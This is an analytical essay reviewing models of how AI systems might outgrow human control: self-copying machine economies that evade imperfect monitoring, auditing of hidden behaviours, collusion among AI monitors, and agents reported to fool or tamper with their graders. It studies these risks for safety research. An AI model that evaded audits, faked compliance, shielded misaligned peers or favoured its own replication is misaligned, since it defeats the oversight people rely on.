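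Christiano suggested that Critch might be thinking of Wei Dai's argument about coordination. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that companies stop growing partly because people with different aims have to monitor, persuade and bargain with each other. The number of pairs of employees grows faster than the number of employees, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid most of this work and could grow much larger. A country might put its whole economy under copies of one AI system and outcompete countries that refused.

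This advantage is real and doesn't depend on saving more, but it favours shared values of any kind. Copies of an AI system devoted to human welfare would coordinate as well as copies of one devoted to steel. Groups whose members want different things, including most human societies, would be at a disadvantage. Even so, if several countries had equally good AI systems, each could reorganise in the same way, and none would necessarily dominate.

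Critch confirmed that a theme of the production web story was that the parts of each culture that maximise production would cooperate so well with each other that they would overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked for a concrete example. If the United States and China both had widget industries, he asked, why would American firms share what they know with Chinese ones? He argued that a firm that gave its knowledge away would earn less than one that sold it, so competition would select against giving it away. Selling the knowledge would also be the best way for the firm to benefit the United States.

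Critch answered that highly automated companies can negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but two monopolies that care about their shareholders could make the same deal. Critch then proposed to sort out the confusions in a new post, and Christiano considered writing a summary. They had not agreed on what would give firms with no interest in people an initial advantage.

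They also did not settle whether the firms in Critch's story are aligned. Critch imagined an automated chief executive that at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the system to stop asking, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Each company's board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch sees this mainly as a failure of bargaining. Christiano called it a plain case of misalignment, because the system keeps the board happy from day to day while its decisions move further from what the board really wants.

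Critch objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small errors can multiply. A system that preserves 99.99% of what matters at each step has preserved almost nothing after a million steps. Like Alexander's hundred layers of companies, Critch's example assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Christiano replied that a system that knows it could serve its owners much better, and doesn't, is already badly misaligned. The remaining question is whether people can check such systems often enough without losing too much business.

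### Taxes, war and AI that is hard to align

A small tax can offset a small difference in saving. With a 10% return, wealth grows by 9.5% a year for someone who reinvests 95% of their income and by 9.9% for someone who reinvests 99%. An annual tax of 0.4% on the higher saver's wealth closes the gap in growth rates, even if the government gives none of the revenue to the lower saver. Christiano noted that existing taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers. If one person reinvested 25% of their income and another reinvested all of it, closing the gap would take an annual tax of 7.5% of the higher saver's wealth, or three quarters of their income.

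High savers could move to countries with lower taxes, and those countries would grow faster. Christiano thought this process would be even slower, and that losses of property in war would matter far more. If one party saves 95% and another saves 99%, the slower saver loses 31% of their share over 10,000-fold growth. A country that lost a third of its wealth in a single war would lose more. Critch and Christiano both worried about war between groups of countries that save at different rates, since the faster-growing side might not wait for compound growth to increase its share.

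Shulman, who joined the exchange, expected governments to step in before competition went that far. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than half of the world's output. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought they would be strong enough to stop unrestrained competition, and few enough to agree to do so, if their AI advisers honestly told them it would kill everyone, including them. He conceded that they might knowingly take enormous risks anyway. Critch thought there was a 10% or greater chance that humanity would go extinct this century because cultures raced to give up control of their technology.

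Another participant imagined leaders handing military decisions to AI systems that mean well but bargain badly. The systems threaten automatic retaliation, which they consider the safest policy, and a war begins too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so bad at predicting disaster. If they did, careful saving and investing would not have helped them.

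Aligning AI also costs money, and it matters whether people pay once or continuously. If making an AI system trustworthy costs its owners 10% of their wealth at the start, they keep 90% of their share. If it lowers their return by a tenth every year, they keep only about 40% of their share after 10,000-fold growth, even if they reinvest as much as everyone else. A country that requires human checks could face such a continuing cost.

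If people can't align their AI systems at all, the reinvestment rate hardly matters, because wealth that a system won't return on request no longer belongs to them. Christiano made this exception from the start, arguing that preserving human values takes few resources unless it turns out to be hard to make an AI system do what its owner wants. Shulman agreed that most of the danger came from this case, and thought competition mattered mainly because it would push companies and governments to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom.

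## Can market prices hold back AI systems that favour their own growth?

The argument about reinvestment assumes that people's machines eventually produce something for people. In an ordinary market, prices are supposed to ensure this, because a machine that makes nothing anyone wants is worth little, so its owner stops running it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models whether prices still ensure this when machines copy themselves and buyers can't be sure what software each one runs. In the model, prices can do so if buyers see the software perfectly, but otherwise the only stable outcome is an economy that makes nothing but machines.

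### An economy of self-copying machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and consumption goods, which stand for everything people want. Hardware and electricity together produce output, and the output can become either more hardware or consumption goods. The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit, because natural resources are limited. People own the electricity and the firms. A unit of hardware lasts one round, so the economy has to replace all of it each time. If H units of hardware produce F(H, 1) of output, people get

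C = F(H, 1) − H

In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine is one unit of hardware with software that determines how to divide its output. A machine of type h produces up to h copies of itself, including its software, before making consumption goods. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods for people. Ten machines with h = 1.1 produce eleven copies. The owner decides only how much electricity to supply, so people can always unplug a machine. Ely and Szentes regard this as a best case for humans. The machines don't plan or want anything, and unlike the AI systems in Hendrycks's argument, they don't compete directly with people.

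A simple production function makes the results easier to follow:

F(H, E) = 4HE / (H + E), with E = 1

One machine produces 2 units. Replacing it takes 1, and people get the other 1. Two machines produce 2.67, but replacing them takes 2, so people get only 0.67. Half a machine leaves them 0.83. One machine is therefore efficient, meaning it gives people as much as possible.

This function is chosen for simplicity and doesn't meet all the paper's technical conditions. One condition is that the value of extra hardware rises without limit as hardware becomes scarce, but here it never exceeds 4. That condition conflicts with the paper's ceiling on what a single machine can produce, and the results below don't depend on it.

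For each version of the economy, Ely and Szentes look for equilibria, or sets of prices at which supply matches demand and firms just break even. They then check whether each equilibrium is stable, meaning that if a copying error gives a few machines a slightly different h, those machines can't outgrow the normal ones.

### When buyers can see the software

If buyers can read a machine's software, each type has its own price. In the example, a normal machine costs 1 and a unit of electricity costs 1. A firm that buys both gets a copy it can sell for 1 and consumption goods worth 1, so it breaks even.

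Now suppose a variant with h = 1.1 appears, and buyers will pay nothing for machines of that type. It would make 1.1 worthless copies before it made anything its owner could sell. The owner would get only 0.9 of consumption goods for 1 of electricity, a loss of 0.1, so the owner leaves the machine switched off and it makes no copies.

The efficient economy can be stable in this case, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Suppose buyers paid 1 for every type of machine. The owner of the variant could then sell 1.1 copies and 0.9 of consumption goods for a total of 2, exactly what a normal machine earns, and the variant would spread even though buyers could see what it was. Its price would depend on each buyer expecting the next one to pay 1 as well. There is some reason to think this wouldn't last, because at any price between 0 and 1, a firm that bought the variant would lose money by running it.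 Once the price fell below 1, sellers would therefore have to keep cutting it.

### When buyers can't see the software

If nobody can tell variants that favour their own growth from normal machines, both sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Each variant makes 1.1 copies a generation and each normal machine makes 1, so after 50 generations there are about 117 times as many variants as at the start. No price stops the variants from spreading, so the efficient economy is unstable.

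Only one equilibrium passes this test. In the example, it has three machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to produce the 1 unit of output needed to replace the machine. Total output is 3 units, 50% more than in the efficient economy, but people get none of it. No variant can grow faster than the rest, because no machine has enough electricity to make more than one copy.

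People lose everything here in absolute terms. They still own all the electricity and all the firms, but the price of electricity has fallen to zero. Saving a larger share of their income wouldn't help, since it would only buy more machines of this kind.

Ely and Szentes check whether a small invasion grows, but they don't follow the economy from one equilibrium to the other. To get an idea of that path in the example, suppose one machine in a thousand starts with h = 1.1, every machine stays switched on, and all of them share the electricity equally.

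| Generation | Variants' share of machines | Number of machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 44% | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| 75 | 56% | 2.27 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 66% | 2.91 | 0.02 |

After 50 generations people have lost only 2% of their consumption, but after 80 they have lost nearly all of it. There are still as many normal machines as at the start, but they now have only enough electricity to replace themselves.

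Real owners would probably scrap some machines before then, because most firms would be losing money. If scrapping cost nothing and every machine made 1.1 copies, consumption would fall only to about 0.9. It would fall further only if a series of faster copiers followed, reaching 0.34 if every machine made two copies and zero if every machine could make four. Ely and Szentes note that free disposal leaves their analysis qualitatively the same. Faster copiers would still become more common, since owners couldn't tell which machines to scrap. But because the decline would need many successive variants, people would have much longer to notice it than in the scenario the table shows.

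### Why better monitoring doesn't rescue the efficient economy

Real buyers know something about what they are buying. In the version of the model that Ely and Szentes consider most relevant in practice, buyers see a reading for each machine. The reading equals the number of machines the machine's maker produced, plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. With *a* = 0.1, the readings for normal machines range from 0.9 to 1.1.

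In the efficient economy every machine is normal, so buyers pay the full price for any reading in that range. A variant gives itself away only with a reading above 1.1. Suppose the market is as harsh as it can be and destroys all the copies whenever that happens. A variant of type h then leaves, on average, this many surviving copies:

h × G(1 + a − h)

G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The paper's Equation 9 gives the rate at which this number changes as h rises:

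G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, or how common errors of a given size are. The left-hand term is the gain from making more copies, and the right-hand term is the loss from getting caught more often. When h is barely above 1, the gain is close to 1. The loss is close to 0, because only the largest errors would push the reading out of range, and those are extremely rare. A small increase in h therefore brings a net gain.

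Suppose, for instance, that errors near zero are the most common and that errors become steadily rarer towards 0.1. Buyers then have a 12.5% chance of catching a variant that makes 1.05 copies of itself, so it leaves 0.92 surviving copies on average and dies out. They have only a 0.5% chance of catching one that makes 1.01 copies, so it leaves 1.005 and spreads. Cutting the excess over one copy to a fifth cuts the risk of being caught to a twenty-fifth.

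More precise readings don't change this. With a = 0.01, buyers catch the 1.01 variant half the time, but a variant that makes 1.0001 copies still spreads. The paper's main result, Theorem 3, is that if the readings are at all imperfect, the only stable economy is the one in which people get nothing.

The theorem doesn't cover speed, but monitoring that is ten times as precise makes the invasion a hundred times slower. With a = 0.1, the fastest-growing variant gains about 0.5% a generation and takes around 140 generations to double. With a = 0.01, it takes around 14,000.

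The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, and it would die out. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the error's probability density has no sudden jumps.

It also depends on buyers accepting every reading in the normal range. If someone instead scrapped every machine with a reading above the level that only 1% of normal machines exceed (about 1.086 in the example with a = 0.1), 2.9% of the 1.01 variants would be removed. Their numbers would then fall by about 1% a generation relative to normal machines. Variants that differ less from normal machines would also lose ground.

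A firm on its own has no reason to follow such a rule. Nearly all the machines it scrapped would be good ones that a competitor would buy at almost full price. The firm would bear the whole cost of containing the variants, while everybody would share the benefit. In this respect the spread of variants is an externality, like pollution, and a regulator could require the scrapping that firms have no incentive to do at market prices. So the theorem is a strong argument against relying on prices alone, but a much weaker one against monitoring.

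### The assumption of exact copying

In the model, a machine loads its own software onto every machine it makes. Computer chips, however, currently leave the factory without an AI system on them, and the buyer decides what to run. An AI system that persuaded its owner to order too many chips would waste the owner's money, but the surplus chips might end up running a competitor's system. In that case, the first system would have distorted production without making more copies of itself, so selection would not favour it.

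*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, a 2026 paper, describes EternalSeedBox, a program that rents commercial servers with Bitcoin and installs a new copy of itself on each. This shows that a program can pay for the hardware it reproduces on. But EternalSeedBox can't build servers, so it has to rent them from companies that want money they can spend elsewhere.

Ely and Szentes offer a looser reading of their model, in which copying stands for using AI to train more AI. Inheritance is then much less exact, and developers can interfere with it. Nobody in the model can do that, even in the transparent case, where people can recognise software but can't change it.

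This assumption matters more than any other, because people who can restore trusted software can remove variants without having to find them first. In the example with a = 0.1, no variant gains more than 0.5% a generation if buyers destroy the ones they catch. If owners also reloaded the original software on a random 1% of all machines each generation, they would remove any variants among them and leave the normal machines unchanged. Even the fastest-growing variant would then decline by about 0.5% a generation.

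A trusted copy would also be extremely valuable in the economy that makes only machines. Electricity is free there, so a firm could use as much as it liked to power a single machine running the original software. The machine would produce nearly 4 units, replace itself, and leave nearly 3 to sell, about three times what the whole efficient economy supplied. Other firms would do the same until electricity had a price again. The worst outcome is therefore stable only if everyone has lost the original software or nobody can recognise it.

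Randomly reloading AI systems from a trusted master version protects against errors that arise in the copies, but not against an error in the master. Developers replace their models often, and if AI systems help to build their successors, a small bias could get into a new master. A firm could go back to a two-year-old version to be safe, but it would give up the abilities that newer versions have added.

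Nobody knows how common such a bias is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found across 72 experiments that models associate themselves with good things and tend to favour options aligned with themselves. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data in which five models chose between product descriptions. All five picked GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. But a model's extra preference for its own text was about 2 percentage points, with an upper limit near 4, and could be due to chance.

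If all models favour AI products equally, they may shift spending away from what people would have chosen, but no model gains on the others, so selection requires models to favour their own line. An upper limit of 4 points is less reassuring here than it would be in most contexts because, under Theorem 3, small biases are the ones that prices fail to hold back.

### What buyers know, and for how long

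Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading, taken from its maker, and know nothing about its grandparent or siblings. This makes small deviations much harder to detect than they need to be. In the example with a = 0.1, one reading gives almost no indication of whether a machine makes 1 copy or 1.01, but averaging about 150 readings from the same line of descent would show the difference fairly clearly.

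The ancestry records that Rana and Singh proposed would make such averages possible. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that AI agents don't yet have the systems of identity and registration that markets use for people and firms. They suggest that every agent making a contract might have to be registered to a legally responsible person or company. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their records, and records are of little use against a variant that can edit them.

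The model is too optimistic in this respect because its errors are random and no machine tries to lower its own reading. Buyers of AI services already depend on figures from sellers who have a financial interest in them. Many providers charge by the token, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a provider can report more tokens than its model produced without the customer being able to tell. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) raises a similar concern about hidden reasoning steps and calls to other models, which customers pay for but can't observe or dispute. A self-promoting AI system could hide its extra use of computing power among these steps and calls.

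Companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave developers an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. New criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. For many of these topics, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so large customers, like the firms in Ely and Szentes's model, may be able to get information that the public can't.

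In 2023, the blog Marginal Revolution responded to the first draft by suggesting several changes to the model. One was to let costs rise as production expands, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But each extra machine already earns less than the last because the electricity supply is fixed, and rising costs would slow variants and normal machines alike. Another suggestion, richer contracts, is more promising. The machines in the model have no wishes, so a contract can't motivate them, but it can motivate their sellers. Sellers who had to pay for the damage done by a machine's descendants would have a reason to keep a clean copy and check what they sold.

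The post also suggested variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. The owners of those machines would lose money directly, which would give them a reason to hunt the variants down.

Finally, the model measures time in generations of unspecified length. A variant that doubles in 140 generations takes 700 years if a generation is the working life of a server, say five years, but just under three years if it is a weekly update to a company's software agents. The danger is therefore greatest where AI systems copy software quickly onto existing hardware. But the number of copies in such cases depends on how many servers are available, and people can replace the software in an afternoon.

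### What auditors would have to measure

The dispute over monitoring is about how the detection rate changes with the size of the deviation. If auditors remove every variant they catch, they have to catch about 9% of those that make 1.1 copies, 1% of those that make 1.01, and 0.1% of those that make 1.001. A detection rate that shrinks in proportion to the deviation can therefore be enough, but in the market that Theorem 3 describes, it shrinks faster.

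Existing studies mostly deal with large defects, which buyers can often avoid with very little information. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*..., Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make decisions themselves or delegate them to an AI system from a pool of ten. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A label showing each system's accuracy helped people enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though a third of the bad ones carried a good label. With full information, people avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. This supports the idea that buyers punish defects they can see, but the good and bad systems differed in accuracy by 75 percentage points, so the study is weak evidence of how buyers would treat a system that favours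 its own copies by 1%.

Auditing is harder when a model conceals its behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was also trained not to disclose. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, and in 58% with the best additional tool. The investigator reliably found self-promotion, which showed up in ordinary conversation. It did much worse on models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training against disclosure.

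A detection rate of 35.5% would be more than enough to eliminate a variant that makes 1.1 copies of itself, since only 0.71 would survive. But an owner who acted on all ten of the investigator's guesses would also scrap many sound models. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't test how weak a behaviour could get before the investigator stopped noticing it.

Some work on monitoring commercial models varies the size of the change to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces a test set of altered models, with changes as small as a single step of further training or the removal of about a thousandth of the weights. The aim is to let auditors choose how large a change should raise an alarm. *API-TAIL* (2026) pools the answers to many requests to detect whether a provider is secretly using a different model. With a few hundred requests, costing cents, the method detected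 a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time, and it met its false-alarm standard on all 26 honest services.

Both methods compare a model with a known original, as random reloading would. Pooling answers serves the same practical purpose as averaging 150 readings. But the methods only detect that a model has changed, and developers change their models all the time for good reasons. An auditor would still have to work out whether a change makes the system direct more resources to its own copies.

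An experiment could measure this directly by training agents to divert 10%, 1% or 0.1% of their computing budget to running or promoting copies of themselves, mixing them with normal agents, and having auditors look for them with and without access to a trusted original. The researchers would need to include agents trained to conceal the diversion, and to report false alarms as well as detections. If auditors caught 1% diversion at least 1% of the time without wrongly flagging many normal agents, ordinary monitoring could hold back variants that divert that much. If auditors could not detect diversion even well above 1%, owners would have to rely on replacing software whether or not it looked suspicious.

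## Does AI's dependence on people protect them?

In Ely and Szentes's model, every machine runs on electricity that people own, yet people can still end up with nothing, so owning something AI needs is not enough to protect them. People might do better if they could favour the AI systems that treat them well, or bargain for a share of what AI produces. Two models from November 2026 examine these possibilities. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection favours AI systems that help the people who repair them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what people can get from an AI that depends on them but doesn't care about them.

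A mutualism is a relationship that leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other. The hope that people and machines will have one goes back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler, whom Lo and Zhao quote, suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on animals. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because people depend on chickens and keep billions of them in conditions few people would choose for themselves.

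In the model from *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (April 2026), mutualism also depends on incentives and governance. The November models focus on whether those incentives would last.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao divide AI into instances, each a fixed amount of computing, and group instances that share a policy into lineages, such as one family of models. In each round of training and deployment, an instance can put all its resources into making more instances, or it can give up a fraction c of those resources to provide people with a service. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned, so a lineage's alignment is the share f of its instances that help people, whatever the AI's goals are.

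Occasionally something that all the instances share breaks down, such as their weights or their power supply. This happens with probability p in each round. An instance then leaves A copies through its lineage's own efforts, and H more if people restore it. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. In a normal round, an instance that keeps everything for itself leaves m copies. If people provide nothing except repairs, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

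p log[A + (1 − s)H + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The first part covers failures and the second covers normal rounds. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from round to round, so no number of good rounds can make up for one that leaves no survivors.

Suppose a failure occurs in one round out of 50, and helping costs an instance a tenth of its resources. People judge perfectly, the AI can't restore itself, each restored instance leaves one copy, and m is 2. A lineage that never helps doubles every round until the first failure wipes it out. A lineage whose instances all help loses no instances in a failure but grows only 1.8-fold in a normal round. If a fifth of the instances help, the lineage grows 1.96-fold in normal rounds and loses 80% of its instances in the failure. After 50 rounds with one failure, it is about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

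The share of helpful instances that grows fastest is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The ratio p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The rest is what the lineage can get without paying for it, because people restore some unhelpful instances by mistake and the AI can restore others itself.

In the example, selection favours AI that gives no help at all unless people judge correctly more than about 85.5% of the time, even if the AI can't restore itself. If the AI's ability to restore instances reaches about 20% of people's ability to do so, selection favours no help even if people judge perfectly. When people judge correctly 95% of the time, that limit falls to about 13%.

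Helping people in general doesn't give an AI lineage an advantage over its rivals. If engineers repair everyone's systems equally, an AI system that keeps those engineers healthy also benefits its rivals. This is why dependence alone does so little to protect people in the model.

The insurance argument also assumes that instances of one lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of a model may behave much more alike. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances make the same choice each round. With the numbers above, people would then have to judge correctly more than 99.4% of the time, or, if they judged perfectly, the AI's ability to restore itself would have to stay below about 0.6% of theirs. Every instance would help within those very narrow limits.

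Paying for good service in normal times works much better. If people judge correctly 90% of the time and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, a reward worth 12.5% of its normal output makes up for this. Selection then favours a lineage whose instances all help, even if the lineage can restore itself. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's argument that customers breed AI for usefulness. But the reward has to grow with the AI's output. If output grows tenfold and people's payments stay the same, the incentive shrinks by nine tenths. People's ability to keep paying enough would depend on their wages, property and political power.

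### How the insurance can lapse

An AI lineage can also spend resources on its own backups. In the example, each unit it spends on helping people brings ten units of restoration after a failure. Selection favours helping if a unit spent on backups brings nine, but favours backups and no help at all if it brings eleven. Because Lo and Zhao's AI lineages switch abruptly from one to the other, a small improvement in backup technology could end the incentive to help.

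Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can repair only a fixed total amount of AI, and the AI's own repair capacity per instance starts at 4% of theirs. If the number of instances grows fivefold, each gets a fifth as much repair from people, and the ratio rises to about 20%, the level at which help disappears. This depends on the kind of repair, because a technician can replace only so many servers a day, while a software patch can serve a million copies as easily as a thousand. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao assume repairs that scale like software patches.

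People might also stop judging carefully. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, and everyone may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao imagine that some people restore AI systems carefully, others restore them at random, and both groups pass on their habits. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, careful people make an extra effort for no extra benefit, and their share of the population falls towards zero. In the example, selection favours AI that helps at all only if careful people who judge perfectly make more than 71% of the decisions. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful judgement can spread, but only once enough people practise it.

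Human habits can change without inheritance, so free-riding could undermine careful judgement in much less than a human generation of 25 or 30 years. If a company pays to investigate its AI supplier after an outage, it improves the incentives for every supplier, so its competitors benefit without paying. Firms in Ely and Szentes's model face the same problem when they scrap suspicious machines. A government or an industry body could pay for evaluations on everyone's behalf, but Lo and Zhao don't model such institutions.

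### When some help is too little

Selection could preserve some helpful behaviour and still leave people worse off in absolute terms. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful instances raise human population growth and unhelpful ones lower it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, people need the helpful share to be more than

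harm / (benefit + harm)

where benefit and harm are the effects of one helpful and one unhelpful instance. If they are equal in size, more than half the instances have to help. In the running example, at most a fifth do, so a helpful instance has to do over four times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. If it doesn't, and AI can outgrow the human population without any help, the number of people eventually falls to zero.

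If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population can repair less of it. Each failure then destroys more AI, its harmful influence weakens, and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population can't fall to zero in this case. AI's dependence protects people by making AI collapse, but many people could be worse off before it did.

Between these cases, chance affects the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing in 52% of runs. In one run where people did well, there were five failures during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where they declined. The extra failures slowed AI's growth, which gave the human population time to grow and become better able to repair it.

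Nobody has good estimates of the quantities in this model. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from illustrative ranges, and in 2.4% of them selection favoured enough help for people to survive when AI was very abundant. A reward worth 20% of an instance's normal output raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they aren't probabilities, but they suggest that regular rewards matter much more than gratitude after a breakdown.

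### What people can get by bargaining

Mohseni models dependence as a bargaining problem in which people get a share x of the world's resources and the AI gets 1 − x. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. An AI with θ below 1 needs people, and to be fully productive it has to leave them at least a share x̄, enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on.

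The test is whether people are better off than they were before AI, when they had all the resources but could do less with them. Mohseni writes x_h for the share of resources that would give people the same standard of living as before. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, x_h is 0.1, so people's share could fall from 100% to 10% without lowering their standard of living.

An AI that cares only about its own output won't give up a share for nothing. If it cooperates, it produces at full efficiency with the fraction 1 − x of all resources. If it doesn't, it has all the resources but produces only the fraction θ of its full output. It therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ. People need more than x_h, and the AI has to leave them at least x̄. A share that meets all these conditions exists only if

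θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x_h at 0.1 and x̄ at 0.05, exchange can keep people above their old standard of living until the AI could produce 90% of its output without them. If AI only triples the productivity of resources, x_h is a third and the limit falls to about 67%. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with and without people. Capability still matters indirectly if more capable systems need people less, as Mohseni assumes.

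People may not get a share that large even when the AI could spare it. Suppose the AI depends on people completely but has nearly all the bargaining power, and a breakdown in cooperation would leave people with half the welfare they had before AI. The AI can then offer 5% of resources, just enough to keep its suppliers working. By Mohseni's measure, this gives people about 62% of their pre-AI welfare, which they accept because a breakdown would leave them with less. Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. A share that left both sides better off existed in 62.3% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI reached one in only 36.8%. These figures also depend on the chosen parameter ranges.

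Bargaining power also depends on whether suppliers compete. If several identical groups can provide what the AI needs, they undercut each other until none gets more than it would if cooperation broke down. A group that alone controls advanced chips can do much better, but everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. When θ is 1 and x_h is 0.1, they can stay above their old standard of living if the AI would lose more than 10% of its full output in a conflict. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people. Without such leverage, people need an AI that cares about them, which Mohseni calls alignment. If the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to people's, it eventually has to care about almost nothing except people, though it may not have to if its goals can be satisfied.

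### Sanctions and the tipping point

Even if an AI system cares about people, competitors that don't may replace it. Mohseni compares aligned variants, which leave people a share x_a of their resources, with misaligned ones that leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − σq, while an aligned variant keeps 1 − x_a. If each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, the misaligned ones spread whenever

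σq < x_a

Suppose aligned variants give people 10% of their resources, monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants, and each one caught loses half its resources. Misaligned variants then lose 20% on average, more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out.

This changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because the misaligned ones don't report each other. Let z be the misaligned share of the population and q₀ the detection rate when z is close to zero. The detection rate is then q₀(1 − z), and the tipping point is

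z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀) = 1 − 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

If 40% of the population is misaligned, the expected sanction is 12%, which is more than the 10% that misaligned variants save, so their share falls. If 60% is misaligned, the sanction is only 8%, and they take over. Using monitors from outside the population removes this tipping point. If better concealment lowered q₀ from 40% to 20%, the expected sanction would never exceed 10%, and even a few misaligned variants could spread.

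The model assumes, but doesn't show, that variants that keep more resources spread faster. An assistant that gives its users 10% of its resources in free help would still outgrow a rival that gives none if the help brought it 20% more customers. It would have 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the rival's resources left for growth.

Mohseni's definition of a sanction is broad enough to include customers leaving a misaligned variant. It therefore covers commercial pressure, but it also makes the result close to a truism. Variants keep helping people if they would lose more by refusing than they would save. Whether this protects people depends on how large that loss is in real markets, which can't be determined from the model.

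Raising penalties can backfire if evaluators make mistakes. Lo and Zhao consider evaluators who misjudge 10% of AI systems. A system loses 10% of its copies by helping people, 15% by faking help, and 20% by escaping human control. A penalty has to remove between about 12% and 56% of a condemned system's copies for real help to be the best strategy. Below that range, ignoring people works better. Above it, honest systems lose so many copies to false accusations that systems that fake help outgrow them. Mohseni's model leaves out false accusations, so it makes strict punishment look safer than it is.

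AI systems already behave in ways that would let them fake compliance. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Around 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. This is evidence that agents can evade evaluation, but not that evasive agents leave more successors.

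### How the models fit together

| | Lo and Zhao | Mohseni |
|---|---|---|
| What AI needs from people | Repairs after shared failures | Labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| Why an uncaring AI would help | People restore helpful systems first | People's cooperation makes it more productive |
| What removes the incentive | Self-repair, careless judgement or scarce human help | Being able to produce nearly as much alone |
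| What counts as protection | The human population survives | People live at least as well as before AI |
| What complete dependence ensures | Human numbers don't fall to zero | A good deal is possible, but people may not get it |

The conclusions in the last row are compatible. People could survive because AI needs them, and still live worse than they did before AI.

The models differ more in how people influence AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, people choose which systems to restore, so selection can favour AI that helps them even though no AI cares about anyone or negotiates. Mohseni's exchange result treats AI as a single party that responds to what it would lose without people. Lo and Zhao's description better fits a world with many competing AI developers. But in Mohseni's model, competition between developers can raise people's share to at most 1 − θ, which is small once AI hardly needs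 people.

Both models also assume that helping is costly. Much useful work isn't, at least to the provider, because customers pay for it.

### Mitochondria, horses and clover

Mohseni considers mitochondria as a possible counterexample, because they are much weaker than their hosts, yet the partnership has lasted. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply much of its energy, and they descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. People in the mitochondria's position might survive for a very long time but have little say in what happens.

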